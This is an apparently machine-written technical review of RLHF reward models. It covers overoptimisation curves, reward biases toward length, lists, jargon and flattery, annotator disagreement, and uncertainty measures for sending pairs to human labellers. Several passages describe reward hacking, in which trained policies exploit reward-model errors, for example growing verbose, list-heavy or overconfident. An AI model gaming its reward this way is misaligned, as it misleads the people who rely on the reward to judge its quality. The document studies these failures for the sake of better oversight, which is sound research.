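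Across four language models and 15 datasets, the answers GPT-4 had marked were consistently outliers. When the policy trained against an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and rose sharply later. However, this measures distance from the starting policy's answers, which differ from the reward model's training data. The choice of novelty measure also matters a great deal, because the pattern depended on the compressed space. In an ordinary reward model's own representation, outliers were scattered and did not reliably coincide with the marked answers.

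In the same work, ordinary reward models that Miao and colleagues had trained on Anthropic's preference data correctly predicted 73% to 75% of held-out helpfulness comparisons, but only 58% to 60% of those in HelpSteer, a dataset from a different source. This gap is close in size to the one between supported and unsupported answers, though HelpSteer may also contain pairs closer in quality or reflect different annotators' tastes.

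Drifting far from the data does damage only when the reward model's overestimates also go unchecked. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to give low scores to answers it might be overrating. They then used it to train a summarisation policy, which moved far from the data and still performed well.

### Overoptimisation curves

The classic measurement of that damage is older. In 2022, a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges for Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learnt from them. Gao and colleagues then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold reward as the policy moved away from its starting point. They measured the distance, d, as the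 square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β·log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases, the gold reward rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

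They trace the two constants to different kinds of error. The first is plain noise. If a score equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, an answer that scores s points above average is really better than average by

s × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise).

Suppose true rewards have a standard deviation of 1. An answer that scores 3 then has an average true reward of 2.97 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 1.5 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1.0. This shrinkage lowers the curve but doesn't make it turn down, because a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the downturn, and so most of β, to failures outside the training distribution. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length where it no longer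 helps.

Noise can also bend the curve if it is larger on novel answers. Suppose 90% of the answers in a large pool are familiar, with a noise of 0.1, and 10% are novel, with a noise of 1.0. True rewards have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Among answers that score 3, 42% are novel and the average true reward is 2.36. Among those that score 4, the average is barely higher, at 2.39, because 80% of them are novel. If the novel answers are also a point worse on average, the average true reward falls from 3.2 at a score of 4 to 2.9 at a score of 5.

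Fresh labels reduce the loss that β captures but not the loss from plain noise, which α captures. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and retrain the reward model on new comparisons at each stage. If α and β stay the same throughout and the distances add up, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold reward rises by β·d·log k. Going from one stage to two therefore adds as much reward as going from two to four.

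Later experiments in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) broadly support this. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated feedback, overoptimisation tended to shrink over successive rounds, while the gains from each round diminished. Restarting each round from the original policy worked reliably, but policies that started from other points often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. This is a reason to label novel outputs soon after they appear.

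Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since found one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may reach. Taken at face value, this means that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the achievable gain by only about 40%. It also means that each doubling of the data justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence.

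The proof assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing anything about the answers' rewards or which answers will be relevant later. An escalation rule chooses pairs based on what the reward model and the policy have already done, and Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work. Their law is therefore best read as describing how slowly labels help when pairs are chosen blindly, and a good escalation rule should do better.

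### Reward errors on familiar answers

Some of a reward model's errors come from its training data, and novelty rejection misses them because the answers resemble that data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features that reward models may overrate: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to each so that it contained more of the feature, changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each pair. Four reward models trained on the same public dataset disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases on average. The rate was about 15% for list formatting and more than 50% for jargon and vagueness.

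The training data explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the dataset, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none, and the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. A reward model can turn a mild tendency like this into a strong rule. The members of an ensemble trained on the same data would probably all learn the same rule, so they would agree, and the estimated information gain from a label would also be small.

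*One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a clean test for one of these errors. For each mathematics question, the reward model scores a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer. A preference for longer answers is not always wrong, but the model should never score an incorrect answer above a correct one just because it is longer. People would readily agree on which of those two answers is better, and both are ordinary, so neither ambiguity rejection nor novelty rejection gives a reason to send the pair to a human.

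The 39.4% error rate on familiar answers comes from pairs designed to expose errors, so it overstates the rate on ordinary outputs. The runs by Dai and colleagues give a better idea. Averaged over the three seeds, the proxy was wrong on 26% of supported pairs and 40% of unsupported ones. At those rates, if fewer than about 39% of pairs are unsupported, most of the wrong verdicts fall on supported pairs, which a novelty rule would not send to humans. Many of these may be near-ties, where a wrong verdict does little harm, and a count of wrong verdicts ignores how far the scores are off. Still, a system that escalates only novel outputs would miss many errors.

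Errors that all point the same way are especially easy to exploit. Suppose we remove the ten novel answers from the earlier hundred, and 45 of the remaining 90 are lists that the reward model scores half a point too high. A list then wins almost every time, and the top score overstates its worth by about 0.7 instead of 0.25. The policy can learn to write lists as a general habit because this error favours them on every prompt, while independent errors favour a different answer on each prompt.

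Removing a known bias can shift the problem to another behavior. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a public reward model and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

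Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a bias has disappeared or shifted to another feature. The difference appears only in what the newly trained policy writes. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported the evidence needed to show that the correction had worked.

A reward model's bias on familiar outputs can also lead the policy to produce novel ones. If the reward model overrates length, the policy's answers may grow longer than any in the training data. A novelty rule will then flag them, but the policy will already have learnt to write long answers from outputs that the rule accepted.

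## Measuring how contested a pair is

An escalation rule also has to recognise familiar pairs that people will keep disagreeing about. The direct method is to ask several people about each pair. Most datasets that do this use only three to five annotators per pair, which is too few to learn much about any single pair.

### What four votes reveal

If 80% of annotators prefer answer A, four annotators picked at random all agree with probability 0.8^4 + 0.2^4, or about 0.41, so the pair looks split 59% of the time. If 50% prefer A, all four agree with probability 2 × 0.5^4, so the pair looks unanimous 12.5% of the time.

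| True share preferring A | Vote of 4-0 | Vote of 3-1 | Vote of 2-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 41% | 44% | 15% |
| 95% | 81% | 17% | 1% |

When contested pairs are rare, many of the pairs with a split vote are not contested. Suppose a fifth of all pairs are true 50-50 pairs, and 95% of annotators agree on each of the others. Then 46% of the pairs with a split vote are ones on which nearly everybody agrees. Thirty votes per pair would be much better, but hardly anyone can pay for that many. With thirty votes, a rule that calls a pair contested when neither answer gets at least 21 votes misses 4% of 50-50 pairs and wrongly flags 6% of 80-20 pairs.

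Measuring disagreement across a whole dataset takes fewer votes per pair than measuring it for a single pair. Two random annotators disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of annotators who prefer A. This is 50% for an evenly split pair and 32% for an 80-20 split. With two votes on each of a thousand pairs, the observed disagreement rate is a good estimate of how much disagreement the dataset contains, but it doesn't show which pairs are responsible.

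The choice of annotators also affects which pairs look contested. MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs, has votes from two crowdworkers and two screened experts on each pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. On 9.2% of them, the experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners. A team that hired only one group would have seen no disagreement on any of these pairs.

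That figure doesn't prove that experts and crowdworkers want different things. Suppose both groups came from the same population and every pair split annotators 80-20. With two annotators per group, the groups would still choose opposite winners by chance in 11% of the cases where both were unanimous. Separating a real difference from chance takes more annotators in each group.

### Near-ties, strong divisions and forced choices

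Unlike votes for A or B, strength ratings can distinguish a near-tie from a pair that divides people strongly. This matters because errors on strongly divisive pairs can do far more harm. Annotators might give a pair +2 if A is significantly better, +1 if A is slightly better, 0 for a tie, and −1 or −2 if B is slightly or significantly better. Ratings of +1, +1, −1 and −1 have the same average as +2, +2, −2 and −2, and both sets amount to a 2-2 vote. The variance is 1 for the first pair, which is probably a near-tie, and 4 for the second, which divides people strongly.

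An even vote can also come from people who have no settled preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that single, anonymous, forced choices, no matter how many are collected, cannot distinguish between three situations: everybody choosing at random, two camps with fixed and opposite preferences, and people who would have called the pair a tie if the form had allowed it.

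Two changes to the form can. A "tie" or "can't say" option reveals how many people have no preference. Asking the same annotators again later reveals how much of the disagreement lasts:

lasting disagreement = 2 × (D_different − D_same),

where D_different is the rate at which two different annotators disagree and D_same is the rate at which one annotator contradicts their own earlier verdict. Suppose half the annotators choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose B 80% of the time. Different annotators disagree 50% of the time, and the same annotator switches 32% of the time, so the lasting disagreement is 0.36. With two camps that never waver it would be 1, and with everybody choosing at random it would be 0.

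The proof assumes that an annotator's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first, so repeats need to be days apart. The method also needs many votes. In their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 ordinary votes per pair, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 votes with a tie option. The method is therefore better suited to measuring a small calibration sample, or averaging over a type of pair, than to routing pairs one at a time.

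Annotators sometimes change their minds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is tiny, but it suggests that when annotators slightly prefer opposite answers, this is weak evidence of a lasting disagreement.

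### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the causes of disagreement. The researchers obtained the individual annotations behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets previously released with only combined labels. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. The researchers took the difference between an annotator's two ratings as that person's preference, counting a difference of 1 as slight and anything larger as significant.

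They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators significantly preferred opposite answers on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

Chance could produce much of the 39%. If 88% of people preferred the same response in each pair, four randomly chosen people would still split on about 40% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues' evidence that the disagreement is more than noise comes from reading the pairs. They drew up a list of causes from 100 diverging examples in each dataset, and three of them then labelled 50 new examples from each. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

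| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

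In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements.

These causes are the researchers' interpretations, and the three researchers agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Still, the necklace example is hard to read as a mistake by either side.

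### Disagreement that is not contest

Some of the causes in the table would disappear if annotators had more time or more information. The clearest example is an error that some annotators missed, such as a wrong dose in a long medical answer. Errors contributed to the disagreement in 14% of the diverging MultiPref pairs and 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

Underspecified prompts are a harder case. A HelpSteer2 user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One answer describes the database software in the first person, and the other displays a command prompt and waits for input. Annotators disagree about what the user meant, which the user could settle with one sentence. On votes alone, the pair still looks contested, because the votes might stay split however many are collected. Some disagreements over complexity are similar. For example, which explanation of Schrödinger's cat is better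 depends on how much physics the reader knows.

Errors and underspecified prompts together account for at most 34% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref and 46% of those in HelpSteer2, which are the totals if no pair has both. By these figures, at least about 26% of all MultiPref pairs and 13% of all HelpSteer2 pairs diverge for other reasons. The estimates come from small samples, and some of these remaining splits will be due to chance.

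Annotators can also disagree because they understood the task differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Each may give the same verdict every time, so the disagreement would persist if they were asked again, and the remedy is to rewrite the instructions.

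Other annotators have no real opinion and answer because the form requires it. Repeating questions does help here, because their answers change from one occasion to the next. In experiments on the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. However, inconsistent annotators may also hold different views from the rest, in which case removing them discards some real disagreement along with the noise.

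Asking annotators for reasons is another way to separate mistakes from real differences. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 500 items from a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators first explained each label they gave, then judged whether each combination of label and explanation was valid. A label without a valid explanation counts as an error, while two different labels with valid explanations count as real variation. Annotators wrote 1,933 explanations and made 7,732 validity judgements for the 500 items. GPT-4 was the best automatic method for finding the errors, but it did worse than people.

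### Small reward margins

All these methods need several human judgements per pair, so a system that handles millions of pairs has to predict disagreement rather than measure it. The predictor that takes the least computation is the reward difference, also called the margin, which should be close to zero if people are evenly divided.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They measured how well a small margin identified contested pairs, meaning those with significant preferences on both sides. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen uncontested one, so guessing gives 0.5. The standard reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every annotator's vote instead of the majority vote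 didn't help.

One reward model, trained to predict average HelpSteer2 ratings, gave a mean margin of 1.57 to pairs on which people agreed and 0.86 to pairs that most annotators called a tie. It gave diverging pairs a mean margin of 1.22, and 1.34 when there were significant preferences on both sides. On average, then, small margins indicate near-ties, not strong disagreement. Answers that divide people often differ in obvious ways, as the two answers about the necklace do. A reward model that has learnt that most annotators lean towards longer answers will give such a pair a large margin.

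Chow's rule, which abstains when the predicted preference is close to 0.5, therefore misses many of the pairs that divide people most. Judge consistency and the quality gap between models also fail to identify contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that language models acting as judges picked a winner about as consistently on pairs that annotators disagreed on as on pairs they agreed on. In Jha's analysis of MultiPref, the expert and crowd majorities differed in 48% to 51% of cases, regardless of how close in quality the two models that wrote the answers were.

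### Reward models that predict a distribution

A reward model can do better if it learns to predict the spread of opinion as well as the average. The mean-variance model of Zhang and colleagues gives each answer a normal distribution of rewards, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, instead of a single number. The difference between the rewards of A and B then also has a normal distribution. Its mean is μ_A − μ_B, and its variance is

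σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

People tend to give similar answers similar rewards, and the correlation ρ accounts for this. During training, ρ is proportional to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie.

Fixed cut-offs turn this distribution into predicted ratings. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted share of each rating matches its share among the annotators' ratings.

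Suppose the two means are equal. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call the pair a tie and almost nobody will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 13% ties, with 31% of annotators significantly preferring A and 31% significantly preferring B. A Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs a probability of 0.5.

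To score how contested a pair is, Zhang and colleagues computed |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), with λ tuned on separate data. A low score suggests a contested pair, because the spread is large compared with the gap between the means. The AUROC was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and the model predicted individual preferences as accurately as a Bradley-Terry model. An earlier mean-variance method, which ignored ties and the strength of preferences, reached 0.55 and 0.57 and predicted individual preferences much less accurately. The best AUROC, 0.65, came from predicting the full distribution of HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings and flagging answers likely to receive both 1s and 5s.

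An AUROC of 0.65 is too low to decide how to handle individual pairs. Suppose 15% of pairs are contested, as in HelpSteer2, and a rule flags the 15% with the highest scores. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread among contested and uncontested pairs, about 28% of the flagged pairs are contested. Picking pairs at random would give 15%, and an AUROC of 0.9 would give about 62%. A rule that withheld labels from every flagged pair would be wrong about nearly three quarters of them and would miss nearly three quarters of the contested pairs.

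Part of the shortfall comes from the test, which classifies pairs as contested based on only a handful of votes. In the earlier example, where a fifth of pairs were 50-50 and the rest 95-5, a predictor that gave every true share exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.75 at identifying split votes. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter definition, so the maximum AUROC on their test will differ, but it is certainly below 1. Testing a contest score properly requires a smaller set of pairs with many more votes on each.

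A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it can't represent the two peaks that two camps produce. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) and *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) both describe reward models that can represent several peaks. Wang and colleagues' model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a possible reward for the answer. Repeating this gives a sample of rewards whose distribution can have any shape.

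Wang and colleagues compared these samples with the individual helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. The predicted rewards formed separate clusters for 38% of answers whose human ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63% of answers that received both low and high ratings. Used as a yes-or-no test of polarisation, this clustering has an AUROC of about 0.63. More flexible distributions have not yet made disagreement much easier to predict.

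### Anchors for the predicted variance

One obstacle is that votes for A or B do not determine the variance. Under a model with independent normal rewards, the probability that a person prefers A is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all these probabilities unchanged. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give a probability of 0.76, and so do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10.

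A common scale would not affect which answers have the largest variance. The same formula has a worse problem for contested pairs. If the two means are equal, the probability is 0.5 whatever the variances are, so the votes on an even pair can't be used to distinguish a near-tie from a strong division. The model has to infer the variance from comparisons with other answers. Fang and colleagues found that the predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated, so the variance added little information beyond the mean.

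They address this by also asking whether each answer, judged by itself, is better than a low threshold and whether it is better than a high one. Suppose these thresholds, or anchors, are −1 and 1. If 84% of people place an answer above the low anchor and 16% place it above the high one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0, but the standard deviation is 3.9. Two anchors are always enough to determine the mean and standard deviation. The cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.5 in Zhang and colleagues' model serve a similar purpose, but they require annotators to rate the strength of their preferences.

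In simulations where the true values were known, the anchored model recovered the means and variances. On real data, Fang and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on MultiPref and tested their accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. Accuracy was 72% for Bradley-Terry, 73% for a mean-variance model without anchors, and 78% to 82% for the anchored versions. But on a second benchmark, PPE-P, one anchored version scored 58.2%, against 59.3% for Bradley-Terry. When they trained policies against the models, the anchored versions stayed stable. The mean-variance model without anchors soon led to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors.

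These results are weaker evidence about contested pairs than they look, because the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from a language model acting as a judge. The datasets had no anchor labels from people. Some of the gain in accuracy may be knowledge passed on from these stronger models. A single automatic score per answer also can't capture disagreement among people, so the learnt variance may partly reflect how hard that score is to predict. Asking several human annotators the anchor questions would avoid both problems, but it would require more labels.

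Every model of this kind learns what people disagree about from answers people have already judged. On a novel answer, the predicted variance is an extrapolation, just like the predicted reward, so a low value is no evidence that people would agree. A contest score is therefore only usable together with a measure of how familiar the answer is.

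## Measuring how far an output lies from the training data

The most common measure of unfamiliarity is disagreement among several reward models trained on the same comparisons. The labels keep the models' scores close on answers like those in the data, but the scores can diverge on other answers. Alternatives that need only one reward model measure how far an answer's internal representation lies from those of the training answers, how improbable its wording is, or how much it resembles artificial outliers. Each of these measures can wrongly rate an unfamiliar answer as familiar.

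### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble of K reward models gives each answer K scores, r_1 to r_K. The usual measure of disagreement is their standard deviation,

u = √( Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) ),

where r̄ is the average score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether such scores really do drift apart. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, differing only in the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons, the models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, for example, the average on a summarisation task was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Some of those choices were probably between answers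 of nearly equal quality, but agreement fell further when Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against one of the models.

An ensemble of five complete reward models needs five times the memory and computation of one. Melo and colleagues instead used small networks on top of one frozen language model, so scoring an answer takes a single pass through the language model. However, these small networks can differ from one another much less than complete reward models can.

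Disagreement between reward models predicts quality poorly unless it is extreme. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models with different random seeds on labels from a gold model. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary answers from the starting policy, and −0.70 among answers selected for very high disagreement. The selection also favoured answers that one of the two models scored very low, which explains part of the stronger correlation. Even so, a rule that flags only extreme disagreement looks safer than one that treats every small difference as meaningful.

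Ensemble disagreement is also worth comparing with a trivial baseline. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studies ensembles that predict how a physical scene will change. For predictions one step ahead and within the training distribution, disagreement identified the worst quarter with an AUROC of 0.80. Over longer predictions, both error and disagreement grew, and the number of steps ranked errors just as well as disagreement did. For reward models, the natural equivalent of the step count is answer length.

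### The constant that differs between prompts

The standard deviation of the scores can be large even when the members agree completely about every comparison. Bradley-Terry training uses only reward differences, so each member can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its fit to the data. Suppose three members give answers A and B these scores:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Difference |
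|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Member 3 | −3 | −4 | 1 |

The scores for A have a standard deviation of 5, yet all three members predict that 73% of people will prefer A. An escalation rule based on the scores would needlessly send this pair to a human. The constants can also hide real disagreement. If the constants have a standard deviation of 5 and the members' independent errors on a novel answer have a standard deviation of 1, the scores' total standard deviation is √26, or about 5.1, barely more than 5.

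Standardising each member's scores over the whole dataset doesn't solve this, because the constants vary from prompt to prompt. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that the expected disagreement is the sum of two parts, one from these constants and one from the members' separate errors. Eisenstein and colleagues remove most of the first part by adding a small penalty on the square of r(A) + r(B) during training, which pulls the two rewards in each training pair towards opposite sides of zero.

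A simpler remedy is to compute the standard deviation of the differences, which is zero in the table. *Wrong Together* (2026) supports this with evidence from a neighbouring field, the use of language model ensembles to simulate human users. It finds that disagreement identifies wrong estimates better for contrasts than for absolute levels, with an AUROC 0.16 higher.

A drawback of score differences is that they also cancel the effect of anything unusual that two answers share. Suppose the policy writes both answers in a new style. One ensemble member adds 5 points for the style and another subtracts 2, but both score A 0.1 higher than B. The members agree about this pair even though they disagree by 7 points about the style. It is therefore safer to also compare each new answer with a fixed reference, such as the starting policy's answer to the same prompt.

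### Shared blind spots

An ensemble gives no warning when all its members make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab write each member's error as a shared part c plus a separate part u_k. If the parts are independent, then

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/K,

expected disagreement = Var(u)·(K − 1)/K,

where disagreement is the mean squared deviation of the scores from their average, with the prompt constants removed. Take five members. If Var(c) is 0 and Var(u) is 1, the error variance is 0.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. If Var(c) is 1 and Var(u) is 0.1, the error variance is 1.02 and the disagreement is only 0.08. The second ensemble has five times the error variance and a tenth of the disagreement.

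Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone are not enough to calculate the error that all members of an ensemble share. If every member scores an answer at 3, its true reward may be 3, or it may be 1 with every member scoring 2 points too high. The scores are identical in both cases, so distinguishing them requires outside information, such as a human label.

Adding members helps less than one might hope. If the members' errors have an average correlation of ρ, K members reduce the error variance only as much as

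K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones would. In a small audit with models from three families, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were worth about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. They measured errors against another learned judge, however, and any noise in that judge looks like an error that the whole ensemble shares. The true figure may therefore be somewhat higher.

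Ensemble members built from the same pretrained model are especially likely to share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models overrated each other's top-scoring answers more when they came from the same pretraining run. When the largest reward models were used to pick the best of many summaries, a single model's pick beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble from five separate runs. All three figures may be too high, because the summaries were compared using a larger reward model trained on the same data.

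Ensemble members that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did, and training against any one of three of the five members alone gave the same result. In another task, the policy's summaries doubled in length. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows formally that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the policy trained on it converges to the one that best fits the biased average.

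Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same way. Suppose five members assign 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points to each unit of some feature. At a value of 10, far beyond the data, their average reward is 10 and their standard deviation is only 0.8. Subtracting the standard deviation lowers the reward only to 9.2, even if people dislike such answers.

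### Gaussian-process heads and feature density

Extrapolation can be made to look uncertain by measuring distance directly. A Bayesian linear head keeps a probability distribution over the weights of the reward model's last layer, which turn an answer's features z into a reward. The variance of the reward is then

zᵀ H⁻¹ z, where H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)·(z_A − z_B)(z_A − z_B)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the labelled pairs, and λ sets how strongly the prior pulls the weights toward zero. For a comparison, z is the difference between the two answers' features, and the formula gives the variance v used in the information-gain formula. Because v depends on the direction of z, a linear head can assign low variance to a region with no labelled pairs if many labelled pairs lie in the same direction.

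The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Jeremiah Liu and co-workers at Google introduced in 2020, makes the variance depend on distance. Adapted to a reward model, it works as follows:

1. Compute the answer's features h in the network's last hidden layer.
2. Convert them into D new features, φ(h) = √(2/D)·cos(Wh + b), where W and b are random numbers drawn once and never trained.
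3. Compute the reward as a weighted sum of these new features, with weights that start from a standard normal distribution.
4. After training, go through the labelled pairs and add up the precision matrix, Σ⁻¹ = I + Σ p(1 − p)·ΔφΔφᵀ, where Δφ is the difference between the two answers' new features.
5. For a new pair, report the variance ΔφᵀΣΔφ.

The second step makes the method sensitive to distance. The product φ(h)·φ(h′) is close to 1 for two answers with nearly the same features and falls towards 0 as their features move apart. Labels therefore reduce the variance only for answers near those that people compared. The method needs one network and, with D at 1,024, a matrix of about a million numbers. A later router uses an SNGP head to decide when to send a pair from a reward model to a stronger judge.

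The variance cannot rise above its starting value. With the standard normal weights above, it levels off near 1 for a familiar answer against a novel one, and near 2 for two unrelated novel answers. Setting the starting variance too low will produce confident predictions on gibberish.

Feature density leaves the reward out entirely. The simplest version fits a single Gaussian to the features of the training answers, with mean μ and covariance S, and computes the Mahalanobis distance

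√( (z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ) ).

An output's distance from the training data can be measured in standard deviations of each feature. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 across the training answers and another has 0.1, a change of 1 counts as 0.1 standard deviations in the first and 10 in the second. Fitting this measure takes one pass over the training answers. The average squared distance equals the number of features, so the cut-off should come from held-out training answers instead of a fixed number. With thousands of features, estimates of the smallest variances are unreliable, and the features with those variances can dominate the distance.

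Preference data usually contain several kinds of answer, so a single Gaussian fits them badly. Suppose answers have one feature, which equals −5 for 100 training answers and 5 for another 100. People compared each of them with a separate reference answer whose reward is known to be zero, and the votes were roughly even. The linear head starts with a weight variance of 1, and the Gaussian process has a length scale of 2, which sets how quickly similarity fades with distance.

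| Feature value of the new answer | Linear head, variance | Gaussian process, variance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, as in the training data | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 0, in the gap | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

An answer in the gap is unlike any of the 200 training answers, yet the linear head and the single Gaussian both treat it as the most familiar of the four. A mixture of Gaussians would avoid this, as would the measure Dalitz used for rejection, the distance to the nearest training answers.

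### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ* compares four common methods under the same conditions:

- 20 small networks on the features of one frozen language model
- eight sets of low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to the layers of a shared language model
- 20 random dropout masks, each switching off some features before the last layer of a language model whose own probabilities imply a reward
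- a Bayesian linear head, without the factor p(1 − p) in H

The comparison trains each of these on three preference datasets and tests it on RewardBench. Every answer gets an interval around its reward, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. Let a be the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, CT the share that it ranks confidently and correctly, and CF the share that it ranks confidently but wrongly. The main score is

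CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a).

A model that is right on 80% of pairs, with CT at 50% and CF at 5%, scores 0.46. If CF doubles to 10%, the score falls to 0.32. A model that is never confident scores zero.

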